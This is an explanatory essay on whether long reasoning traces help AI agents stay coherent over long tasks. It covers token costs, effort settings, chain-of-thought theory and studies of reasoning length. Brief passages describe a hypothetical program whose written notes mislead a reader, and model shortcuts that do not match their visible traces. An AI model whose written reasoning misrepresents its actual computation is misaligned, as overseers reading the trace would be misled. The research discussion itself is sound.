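# Does Verbose Reasoning Keep Long-Running AI Agents Coherent?

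## What does an agent write during a long task, and what pushes it to write less?

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly four characters or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. It predicts one token, appends it, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text to predict the next. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes something, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

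Every token costs money and adds waiting time, so developers have good reasons to make agents write less. The worry is that a terser agent will lose track of its task and forget a constraint, repeat a search, or reread a file. Whether that worry is sound depends on whether the text an agent writes affects its later steps.

Verbose reasoning might keep a long-running agent coherent because the model has nowhere else to store what it learns during a task. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold its general knowledge, and they don't change during a task. Its knowledge of the current task comes from its context, which is all the text it can read when it produces the next token. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this a "working memory" and gives its maximum size, the context window, as up to a million tokens on current Claude models. A finding from earlier in the day is lost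 unless it is still in the context or in a file that a tool can fetch.

### One short session

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* includes part of a coding session. A user reports that a login test fails after an hour of uptime and asks the agent to find the cause and fix it. With a few details added, the session could go like this.

The context initially contains the product developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools, and the user's request. The model begins a turn by writing a reasoning trace, in which it reasons that a failure after an hour suggests that something expires, perhaps the login credential, or that the server's clock may be drifting. Then it tells the user that it will read the login code first. Next it writes a tool call, a short structured block that names a reading tool and the file `auth.py`. The model then stops, and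 the turn ends after the harness, the ordinary program that runs the loop, carries out the call and appends the file's contents to the context.

On the second turn the model gets all of this again, plus the file. It notes in its trace that the credential lasts 3,600 seconds, that the clock is fine, and that the retry code reuses the old credential. It calls the test runner with a shortened credential lifetime, and the output shows the failure. On the third turn it tells the user that the retry path never refreshes the credential, and edits `auth.py`. On the fourth it runs the tests, which pass. On the fifth it writes a closing summary with no tool call, so the loop ends.

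By then the findings are recorded in different places. The fix is in `auth.py`, where any later turn can read it. The diagnosis is in the trace and in the remark to the user. Only the trace records that the clock is fine. This hardly matters in a five-turn session, but on turn 90 of a harder task, an agent without that record might check the clock again.

Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines the reasoning trace as an intermediate response that works through a task step by step. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* shows that in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, a marker switches the output to a separate channel for the trace, which is the same sort of text as the final answer. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, sorts an agent's output into thinking, tool calls and text to the user, all generated by the same process and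 at the same price per token.

### What the text costs

Each token costs something when the model writes it and again on every later turn, because the harness resends the whole history each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent. The amount of data sent over a conversation is therefore "quadratic" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

Suppose that each of n turns adds r tokens of reasoning. The model reprocesses the first turn's reasoning on all n−1 later turns, the second turn's on n−2, and so on down to the last turn's, which it never reprocesses. The total is

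r·[(n−1) + (n−2) + … + 1 + 0] = r·n(n−1)/2.

Over 100 turns at 500 tokens a turn, the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and reprocesses 2.475 million. At 100 tokens a turn, both figures fall by a factor of five, to 10,000 and 495,000. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the number of reprocessed tokens.

Prompt caching makes those millions of tokens less expensive than they seem. While a model processes a prompt, the server can store the intermediate results for each token. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the server reuses the stored results up to the first token that differs, and the provider charges less for that stretch. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cached token costs between 5% and 50% as much as a new one, depending on the provider, and some models now charge even less. Anthropic's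 *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, a 97.5% discount on input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 for input, $50 for output and $1 for cached tokens.

The table below shows what the 100-turn session with 500 tokens of reasoning per turn costs at those prices. The last column uses the full input price for each turn's reasoning the first time it is sent back, because it is not yet cached, and excludes the surcharge for caching it.

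| Model | Writing the reasoning | Resending it, no caching | Resending it, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.00 | $19.80 | $0.88 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.50 | $24.75 | $2.92 |

So without caching, nearly all the cost of verbose reasoning lies in carrying it along. With caching, the carrying costs less than half as much as the writing on one model and slightly more than the writing on the other. Anyone who argues from the quadratic formula alone that agents must write less is arguing from prices that few long sessions pay. (Cached prices also change what one saves by deleting old text, which is a separate problem.)

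Cached tokens still take up room in the context window. Caching also doesn't reduce the time spent writing, since every output token needs its own pass through the model.

Reasoning is also only part of the text that accumulates. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) breaks down one coding agent's session round by round. The cost of cached text rises steadily, output dominates when the agent plans or edits, and fresh input dominates when it reads code and test results. Katz, O'Keefe and Yee (2026), of the coding-tool company Cursor, report in *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* that spending has shifted as agents work longer and carry more context from step to step.

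Writing less may not reduce the total text an agent processes if it loses track of its work and needs more turns. If each turn of the same 100-turn session also adds 1,500 tokens of tool output, an invented but modest figure, a verbose agent adds 2,000 tokens a turn and a terse one 1,600. The terse agent writes 80% less reasoning per turn, but if it rereads a few files and needs 112 turns instead of 100, it reprocesses more text in total than the verbose one.

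### The pushes toward brevity, and the push against

The most direct way to make an agent write less is to tell it to. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed the line four days later after finding that it hurt coding quality.

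Developers can also train a model to write less by adding a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer outputs. The model then writes briefly without being instructed to.

The effort setting lies between the two. Users choose a level from "low" (or "none", on some OpenAI models) up to "max", and the setting is mostly text in the prompt. In GPT-OSS, as *What Is Reasoning* shows, it is a line in the system prompt that reads "Reasoning: low", which the model has been trained to respond to. Claude's effort level also becomes part of the prompt. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate parameter sets the hard limit, at which the output is cut off.

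At low effort, the model has learned to cut back on much more than writing. According to Hallie, the effort level also controls how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues before checking in with the user. Anthropic adds that lower levels lead to fewer and terser tool calls, and warns that in long agent prompts Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. An agent that skips the test run at low effort may therefore look forgetful when it is only doing less work.

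Changing the effort setting doesn't affect all kinds of text in the same way. On Claude Fable 5.2, it barely changes the length of replies, so Anthropic tells developers to control that through the prompt. Anthropic also notes that its newer models write fewer progress updates between tool calls at higher effort. Raising effort on these models can therefore produce more reasoning and less visible commentary at once. A study that compares "low" with "high" effort is comparing two working styles, so it can't isolate the effect of the words alone.

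The training that produced reasoning models pushes the other way, because rewarding correct answers often lengthens reasoning. Raschka recounts that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 rewarded it for correct final answers and the right format but ignored the reasoning trace. The model still came to write intermediate explanations, backtrack and correct itself, which takes a lot of text. Anthropic writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that Claude Opus 4.7 is verbose, which makes it smarter on hard problems but also produces more output tokens. Hallie writes that Anthropic watches for "overthinking" during training, however, because it makes the model less effective.

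### Amount, retention and source

The same post from Anthropic shows how easily people confuse different kinds of "less text". Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. In March it lowered the default effort from high to medium, later that month a bug began deleting the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, and in April it added the 25-word limit. The three changes had little in common, but together they looked to users like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

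How much the model writes is one variable. To test its effect, an experimenter has the same model write more or less on the same tasks and keeps everything else the same, including what stays in the context.

Whether the reasoning stays in the context on later turns is a separate question. To test it, the experimenter should let the model write as it normally does, then remove old reasoning from the history. This never fully isolates the effect of keeping the reasoning, because models respond to the removal by changing what they write. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted reasoning more than two turns old, their agents wrote up to twice as much reasoning per turn as before.

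How a model becomes brief matters too. A model made brief by training has different weights from its verbose counterpart and may have learned which steps it can safely leave out. A model under a word limit has its usual weights but has to follow an awkward instruction. A model set to low effort follows a signal it learned in training and does less of everything. A fair comparison would use each method to shorten the output to the same length. Bad results from prompting are weak evidence about training, and vice versa.

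The settings for retaining reasoning are separate from those for effort. OpenAI lets developers choose whether the model sees reasoning from the current turn only or from all turns, and with the GPT-5.6 models it changed the default to all. Anthropic's recent models also keep earlier reasoning, which older ones dropped. Anthropic's documentation counts a user's message and all the work it sets off as one turn, so the whole login repair is one turn, while most research papers (and the rest of this discussion) would count five. An older Claude model that works for 200 steps on a single request therefore keeps its reasoning until the user writes again. Experiments that delete reasoning in the middle of a task are harsher than that older default.

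A trace can be hidden from the user without being deleted from the model's context. Many products show the user a summary of the trace or nothing, but send the full trace back to the model in encrypted form, so users can't tell from the display what the model can read.

### What counts as losing the thread

Coherence, in the sense that matters here, means keeping to the goal, the constraints and the earlier findings over a session. No instrument measures that directly. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, who ran two coding agents on 100 real software bugs, used a set of substitutes that will serve as the working definition:

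- **Success:** the agent's patch passes a hidden set of tests.
- **Identical repeated calls:** a run "loops" if the agent makes the same tool call at least ten times in a row.
- **Re-reading:** a read counts as a repeat if at least 80% of its distinct lines appeared in the output of an earlier read in the same run.
- **Run length:** the number of turns, up to a cap of 200.

Success rates alone would miss much of the effect of removing an agent's history. When the researchers deleted all tool outputs more than two turns old, the agent Trae still solved 70 of the 100 tasks, compared with an average of 74.6 with its history intact. But it did so by redoing work. Its median run grew by 73%, and 29 runs hit the cap.

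The other measures also have faults. Some re-reading is normal and can be sensible. With nothing deleted, 9% of Trae's reads were repeats, as were 19% of reads by the other agent, Mini-SWE-agent. Looping is a clearer sign of trouble, but agents fail in different ways. Under the harshest deletions, Trae looped, while Mini-SWE-agent almost never did and often stopped without producing a patch. An agent that drops a constraint which no test checks will also score perfectly on all four measures. The measures are useful only for comparing runs of the same agent on the same tasks, preferably with several measures together.

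### Memory or clutter

The hypothesis is that an agent uses what it writes as working memory. If so, an agent that writes less, or loses what it wrote, should forget why it made its choices, repeat calls, reread files and take more turns, even when it still succeeds. The effect should be largest for conclusions that exist only in the trace, such as the note about the clock, and small or absent once the agent has written a conclusion to a file.

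The rival hypothesis is that extra text distracts the agent. Anthropic warns of "context rot", its name for the decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens in the context grows. On this view, old reasoning is mostly abandoned guesses and stale plans, so an agent that keeps less of it in context should do better on long tasks.

Anthropic says in its documentation on context windows that more context is not automatically better, but in its documentation on thinking it says that keeping old reasoning has no negative effect on performance. Both could be true if a few hundred tokens of reasoning per turn do less harm than the same amount of irrelevant tool output, or if the reasoning helps enough to make up for the context it uses.

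## Why might written text serve as a model's working memory?

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token in its context into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information into each position from the positions before it, and a small network then transforms the result. The top layer's output at the last position determines the next token. A model with 60 layers applies all 60 for each new token, whether that token is "the" or the answer to a hard sum.

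Within one pass, information only moves up the stack of layers. A layer can use what the layer below it computed, at the current position and all earlier ones, but it can't use its own earlier output. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Iteration Head* that the naive way to carry out a chain of dependent steps therefore needs as many layers as steps. Writing a token avoids this limit because the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer as input on the next pass, making all the layers available for the next step.

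### A sum with and without writing

Suppose a toy model has to start at 7, add 5, multiply by 3 and subtract 4, but has only enough layers for two arithmetic operations in a row. If it has to answer immediately, it gets from 7 to 12 and from 12 to 36, but has no layers left for the subtraction, so it will answer 36 or guess.

If the same model is allowed to write out intermediate results, it can do one operation per pass. The first pass outputs "12", the second takes in 12 at the first layer and outputs "36", and the third takes in 36 and outputs "32", which is correct.

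Real models have dozens of layers and don't need to write anything down for a sum this short, but like the toy model, they would need to write down intermediate results for a sum with 300 operations. The toy model could also have written only "36", since it can do two operations per pass. How much a model needs to write therefore depends on how much it can compute between tokens, and a more capable model may lose nothing by skipping steps that a weaker one has to write out.

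Cabannes and colleagues found that at least very small models learn to read their own output as a running state. They trained two-layer transformers on tasks such as parity, in which the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and writes, digit by digit, whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. The first layer learned to find the end of the input. The second used that position to locate the next unread digit, and the network after it combined the digit with the last state the model had written. A model trained to copy digits reached 100% accuracy on parity after the researchers retrained only that last network.

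### What more steps make possible

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes mathematically how much a model gains in general from writing out steps, based on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic number of steps is about 10, a linear number is about 1,000, and a polynomial number might be a million (n²).

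| Written steps | What transformers can solve | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a small class that circuits of fixed depth can solve | Simulating every finite-state machine, for example tracking the order of five cards through a long shuffle |
| Logarithmic | At most the problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory | Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
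| Linear | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and possibly more | Anything beyond the "context-sensitive" languages, which need no more than linear memory |
| Polynomial | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) | Problems outside P |

Behind the table is a pair of bounds. Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps. Then

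TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n).

A model that writes t intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t steps. It cannot solve problems that need memory of a higher order than t + log n, where n is the length of the input.

In the proof of the left-hand bound, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, which works on a tape of cells. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find out what a cell contains, the transformer looks back for the latest token that records a write to that cell. The text is therefore a log of changes rather than a copy of the tape. An early token can hold the only record of the contents of a cell that the machine hasn't touched since, so deleting the oldest part of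 the log could break the computation at any later point.

Several entries in the last column rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but the cited work does not prove, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the class containing all finite-state machines. The results also assume that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows with the logarithm of the context length. The positive results, but not the upper limits, require three more conditions: attention that splits its weight equally among the best-matching positions, attention from each position to earlier positions but not to itself, and a slightly more general form of the usual normalisation step.

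*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) surveys the field and notes that results change with the type of attention, the precision and the way the model encodes positions. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, prove a similar result for models closer to real ones, with ordinary softmax attention and coarsely rounded numbers. Their proof requires the models to get deeper and wider as the context grows, though only logarithmically.

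The theorems don't settle whether agents should write less, because they ignore constant factors. An agent that writes 100 tokens a turn instead of 500 stays in the same row of the table. The theorems explain why a model that writes nothing will fail at some tasks, but they give no reason to expect harm from an 80% cut.

### Steps and storage

A long computation doesn't necessarily need a large memory. Once the model in the example has written 36, it no longer needs the numbers 7, 5 and 12, only 36 and the instruction to subtract 4.

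Brösamle and Eckstein prove a version of this for summaries. Their model writes a stretch of reasoning, ends it with a summary, and continues from the summary alone. The total number of tokens still grows with the number of steps in the computation, but the context only has to be as large as the computation's working space. They tested the method by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on hard Sudokus, with a summary after every 512 tokens of reasoning. A 12-layer model that was trained only on puzzles needing at most 4,096 tokens solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one million and nine million tokens. However, the summaries contained the solver's complete state, which is easy to specify for a Sudoku but much harder for a debugging session.

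The opposite case is a model that takes many steps but can't add to its memory. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, compares written reasoning with looped transformers, which run the same layers over and over on their internal vectors instead of writing tokens. A compressed loop carries only a fixed number of vectors, or slots, from one round to the next. With s slots of d numbers each, at p bits per number, its memory is

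M = s·d·p bits,

however long it runs. Written reasoning of ℓ tokens from a vocabulary of size V stores about ℓ·log₂V bits, and this grows with every token as long as nothing erases the text.

Zhang proves that an ordinary computer can simulate the compressed loop using memory of order s·d·p + log n + log T, where T is the number of rounds. The computer stores the slots, rereads the input as needed, and keeps a counter. If s·d·p and log T are both polylogarithmic in n (at most a fixed power of log n), then so is the memory required. Complexity theorists widely assume that some problems in P need more memory than that. On this assumption, the loop can't solve the hardest problems in P, the P-complete ones, while written reasoning of polynomial length can.

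The separation concerns growth, and at a given moment the loop can still hold more than the written text. A loop with four slots of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, so the text exceeds the loop's capacity only after nearly 16,000 tokens. An agent that writes 500 tokens a turn would reach that point on turn 32.

The result also doesn't cover every way of reasoning without text. Loops that keep a vector for every position in the input have a memory that grows with the input, and the bound doesn't rule them out. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a hybrid model that generates thoughts in words, compresses them into a fixed-size state and adds that state to the input of an early layer, so its results get back to the early layers without the words ever entering its context.

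Zhang's experiments fit the theory loosely. In one, a model had to follow several chains of pointers through 16 cells at the same time and report where each chain ended. With fewer slots than chains, accuracy averaged 4%, and even with enough slots, only some training runs succeeded. A loop with a vector for every cell got 99.9% on two, four and eight chains. The theorem can't explain the failures with too few slots, since a position among 16 cells takes four bits and each slot had room for far more. The experiment shows that small trained models store roughly one item per slot. In a second experiment, models with a fixed-size state had to recall pairs of items, and the size of the state they needed grew with the number of pairs.

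### Reasoning tokens as variables

The theorems do not establish what the words in a reasoning trace do in a trained model. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, propose that these words work like variables in a program, in that the model stores a value in them, reads it later, and gets a different result if someone changes the value. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on two synthetic tasks.

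The first was multiplying numbers of several digits by the school method, digit by digit with carries. The second was finding the path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down, that gives the largest sum. The usual solution writes a second grid with the best total for reaching each cell. If the top-left corner of the grid is

15 5
41 61,

then the best totals are 15 and 20 in the first row and 56 in the second, and the fourth cell gets 61 plus the larger of 20 and 56, which is 117. Both tasks need a chain of intermediate results. When the model had to answer directly, it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. With written steps, its accuracy on multiplication was nearly perfect.

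The researchers then removed the words ("digit", "carry", "Result of" and so on) from the multiplication traces and trained the model on what was left, a barely readable list of numbers and symbols. Accuracy was about the same, and sometimes higher. This is good evidence that a model can drop the prose around its results without losing accuracy, provided it has trained on traces written that way.

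Next, the researchers had the model store each result in a single special token, whose vector encoded the digits, instead of in several digit tokens. On multiplication, this worked almost exactly as well as full text. The grids had larger values, and accuracy fell by 9% on the 4×5 size. When the researchers merged neighbouring cells so that the model had to do up to three times as much work between stored values, accuracy dropped to near zero for larger numbers. The toy model hit the same limit when it ran out of layers before the subtraction.

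Finally, they changed a value in the middle of a trace, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. In one case they altered a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was working out 8493 × 7. It went on to write 59471 instead of 59451, as expected if it was using the carry. Such changes usually affected the later output as expected on the grid task, but less often on multiplication. When they didn't, the most common reason was that the model had taken a shortcut. For example, when it multiplied 7967 by 1000, it copied 7967 and ignored the altered digits in its working. So the model used only some of the text it wrote, and a reader couldn't have told which parts by looking at it.

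Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model on two artificial tasks, chosen because the intermediate results are easy to identify. Intermediate results are harder to identify in an agent's trace. "The clock is fine" is obviously a result, but "let me look at the retry path first" could be a result, a plan or neither.

### Three jobs that text could do

"Working memory" covers at least three uses of text, and they lead to different expectations about what happens when an agent writes less or loses what it wrote.

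Text can provide **extra computation**. Each written token gives the model another pass through its layers, and once the result is there, the steps that led to it have done their work. If this were all that text did, writing less would hurt on the turn where the model needed the steps, and deleting the steps later would cost nothing as long as the result remained. (On some versions of this idea the tokens don't even have to mean anything, which is why researchers have tried meaningless filler.)

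Text can also **store results**. When it serves this purpose, shortening it is harmless if the findings remain, as in the multiplication traces with the words removed. But an agent that later needs a deleted finding has to look for it again.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, adapted a magic trick to test what happens to values that a model never writes. The user asks the model to think of four numbers without revealing them, then to duplicate the list, rotate it, set one number aside and eliminate the others until one remains. If the model follows the instructions, the last number always equals the one it set aside. Along the way, the model gives only replies like "Got it!", so no number appears in the context. Without written reasoning, most models from 2024 and early 2025 gave matching numbers in fewer than 10 of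 150 trials. Reasoning models, which could write before answering, gave matching numbers in 54 to 150 trials, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding in all 150.

This shows that text can carry values through a long calculation, but not that it stores them across turns, because a reasoning model could pick its four numbers at the very end and work through the whole routine at once. Missing storage also doesn't explain every lapse. In another of their tests, GPT-4o had to answer up to 250 questions about an object it had supposedly chosen, and it avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of trials. That rose to just 21% when the researchers told it at every step what the object was, so most of the contradictions must have had some other cause.

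The third use is **continuity of a plan**. An agent can often fix a bug in either of two equally good ways. Once it picks one, the choice has to stay in the context or show clearly in the work already done. Otherwise, the agent can't recover the choice by rereading the files, because they are compatible with both.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove this for games with a secret. Suppose a model hosts Hangman, chooses a word in its reasoning, and then loses that reasoning. The public pattern is two blanks followed by "zz", which fits both "jazz" and "buzz". When the player asks for an A, the context is the same whichever word the model chose, so the probabilities of its replies are also the same, and they can't be right for both words.

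The researchers played 50 games with each of four open models. After four turns, they made copies of the conversation, asked for the secret word in one copy and proposed a different candidate in each of the others. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when their reasoning was discarded and in 82% to 98% when all of it was retained. A short private note of goals, facts and inferences, which the model rewrote every turn, worked about as well, with pass rates of 76% to 100%. The notes were typically under 100 tokens, about a tenth the size of the retained reasoning.

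So the right few words can preserve a choice, but not always. In a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, Qwen3 32B, one of the four models, passed only 16% of the time with all its reasoning and 18% with the note. These games are also unusual because the model has to keep its choice secret, whereas a coding agent can tell the user its plan or write it in a file.

| Use of text | Effect of writing less | Effect of losing old text | Likely symptoms |
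|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Errors on the turn itself, if a step is too big for one pass | None, if the result remains | Wrong conclusions without extra rereading |
| Storage of results | None, if the findings survive | Extra work when the agent needs a lost finding | Repeated calls, rereading, longer runs |
| Continuity of a plan | None, if the choice and the reason for it survive | Inconsistent choices that rereading may not repair | Changes of approach, undone work, dropped constraints |

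One token can serve several of these uses. When the toy model writes "36", it finishes one computation and stores the input to the next. The uses become distinct over a long session, where the agent may need a finding hundreds of turns after making it.

### How far the comparison with memory goes

The comparison predates today's agents. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe a scientific language model from Meta that used a special marker to enclose step-by-step reasoning, imitating an internal working memory. They argued that a transformer has no explicit working memory and uses its own output as an external one. They also saw a problem with learning to reason from human writing, which can leave out steps that people do in their heads. In their example, a person averaging 43, 29, 51 and 13 might write only "136 ÷ 4 = 34" and keep the running totals of 72 and 123 in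 mind. A model that learns from text this concise learns to skip steps that it may not be able to do in one pass.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds, with time to read the board and add one word before each reset. A person with a notepad can also rely on memory, but they argue that tokens are the model's "sole carrier" of information from one pass to the next.

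Besides the written text, later positions can read the model's internal activations, the vectors that its layers computed at earlier positions. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly define a transformer so that every step can read all of them. For example, when a model writes "12", its upper layers may already have computed 36, and the upper layers at the next position can use that result even though it appears nowhere in the text. Levy and colleagues reply that the model could recompute everything in the stored activations from the tokens.

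Both points are correct. The activations at a word's position in a trace can hold much more information than the word itself, so cutting words that look redundant may remove something useful. But if the harness deletes a passage and the model reprocesses the shortened history, the activations for that passage are lost too. Activations also don't remove the limit on depth, because a result from an upper layer can only get back to the first layer as a token.

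The text also doesn't have to mean the same thing to the model as it does to a reader. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 but writes each number with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one back. The program computes the sequence correctly, but its notes would mislead a reader. This example is hypothetical, but the shortcuts that Zhu and colleagues found are a real, milder case of a model's computation not matching its text.

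Models also make different memory errors than people do. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compares their errors in repeating lists of digits. When models under one of the paper's prompts got a list wrong, they still produced the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. They tended to get only a digit or two wrong in the middle of the list, which is unusual in humans. An agent that misremembers may therefore give a complete and confident account with one wrong detail.

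The most important gap is between what a transformer could do and what it learns in training. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their positive results don't imply that models can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The Sudoku experiments show how large this gap can be. A six-layer model learned the search algorithm well when it worked from summaries. Brösamle and Eckstein trained another six-layer model with every earlier step kept in its context, on puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens. It did worse than the model with summaries, and did badly even on puzzles well short of that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference.

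## Does the length of reasoning help, or only its content?

Models usually answer better when they can reason in writing first. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the model's score from 53.0% to 77.1% and its average output from 1,943 tokens to 8,728. But this comparison can't show whether the model needed all 6,785 extra tokens or only the few that held its results.

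The distinction between length and content matters for an agent under pressure to write less, because it may drop findings along with the extra words. The effect of each is easiest to study in single answers and single tool calls, where researchers can run one question dozens of times without earlier turns affecting the result.

### Hard questions draw long answers

The obvious approach is to compare the length of many answers with their accuracy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to rise with length, peak and then fall, and that wrong answers are often longer than right ones. Long reasoning may reduce accuracy, but differences in how difficult the questions are could also produce much of this pattern.

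Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right using 500 tokens each, and 40% of hard questions right using 5,000. Capping the hard answers at 500 tokens might lower their accuracy to 20%. In that case, length would look harmful in the pooled data because long answers are wrong far more often than short ones, even though the extra tokens doubled the model's accuracy on hard questions.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question. Four open reasoning models each gave 20 answers to every question in three maths competitions and a set of difficult science questions. For one model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, picking the answer with the shortest reasoning gave an average score of 63.4% on the maths, compared with 47.7% for a random answer and 28.9%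 for the longest. Harder questions still needed more tokens than easier ones.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency for shorter reasoning to be correct more often in most of ten models, after subtracting each question's average from both length and correctness. But *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that on questions a model solves only some of the time, accuracy peaks near or slightly below the average length of its correct answers, and drops for answers much shorter or longer. Length hardly matters on questions that are easy for the model or beyond its ability.

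Even among answers to the same question, extra length can be a symptom of an attempt going badly. An attempt that runs into two dead ends might take three times as long as one that finds the right method immediately, and it is more likely to fail. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each reasoning trace into a graph and mark the abandoned steps. The share of abandoned steps predicted wrong answers in all ten models, more consistently than length did.

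They also tested whether the dead ends themselves make a model more likely to fail. They took traces in which DeepSeek-R1 had reached a wrong answer, cut each one off after its first abandoned branch, and let the model continue. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 29% when they also removed the branch and 28% when they replaced the branch with a short summary. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 28%, 36% and 30%. Old dead ends may well mislead a model, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because all these traces had led to wrong answers. Restarting from an earlier point might therefore help even if the deleted text did no harm.

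The length of a model's reasoning is not a reliable measure of a problem's difficulty. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that length correlates with difficulty on problems close to the model's training data, but not on problems with a different structure.

### The same plan at two lengths

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed more of the confound by comparing answers that shared a plan as well as a question. They had 25 existing models answer each question many times, without training any of them. They then paired answers from the same model that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, using text with the numbers masked. Claude Opus 4.8 then repeated the judging on 6,065 pairs.

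Their measure is

Δ = accuracy of the longer answers − accuracy of the shorter answers.

If only the longer answer is right in 6 of 100 pairs and only the shorter one is right in 5, Δ is one percentage point. Pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong don't affect Δ. The results on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, are below in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Models | Δ, first judge | Δ, Opus judge |
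|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models, such as Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Phi-4 | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

In the first and largest group, extra tokens did not help. Most of their apparent harm also disappeared after matching. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between answer length and accuracy was −0.25 before matching and close to zero afterward.

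The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's output, did gain a little from length. Models that other teams built from the same base model, teacher and training recipe did not, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a quirk of DeepSeek's weights. Some models without reasoning training also gained on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points, and Qwen3-0.6B with its reasoning switched off gained 4.6.

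The researchers then used a labelling model, which didn't know which answers were right, to tag the extra text in each longer answer. In the DeepSeek models, the extra text contained more checking, such as verifying a step or plugging a result back into the problem, when the longer answer won the pair than when it lost. The link with verifying also appeared in the independently trained reasoners. Restating and elaborating made no difference in any family.

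This makes checking the most likely source of whatever gains there are, though nobody tested this by adding or removing checks. There may also be a remaining confound: if a model writes more when it runs into trouble within a plan, that would hide a small benefit from length. But it would take a coincidence for these two effects to cancel so closely across 13 models from different developers.

### Why a model's own text makes a better test

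A more direct experiment would rewrite one trace in a short and a long version. This controls the content tightly, but the model then has to continue from text it wouldn't have written. If it does badly, the cause may be the unfamiliar wording rather than the length.

Wang and Reid checked how unfamiliar verbose rewrites are to a model by using speculative decoding, in which the model accepts or rejects proposed tokens according to its own predictions. The model rejected the first token of all 335 rewrites they tried. Comparing pairs of natural answers avoids this problem, but researchers then don't control when the model writes more.

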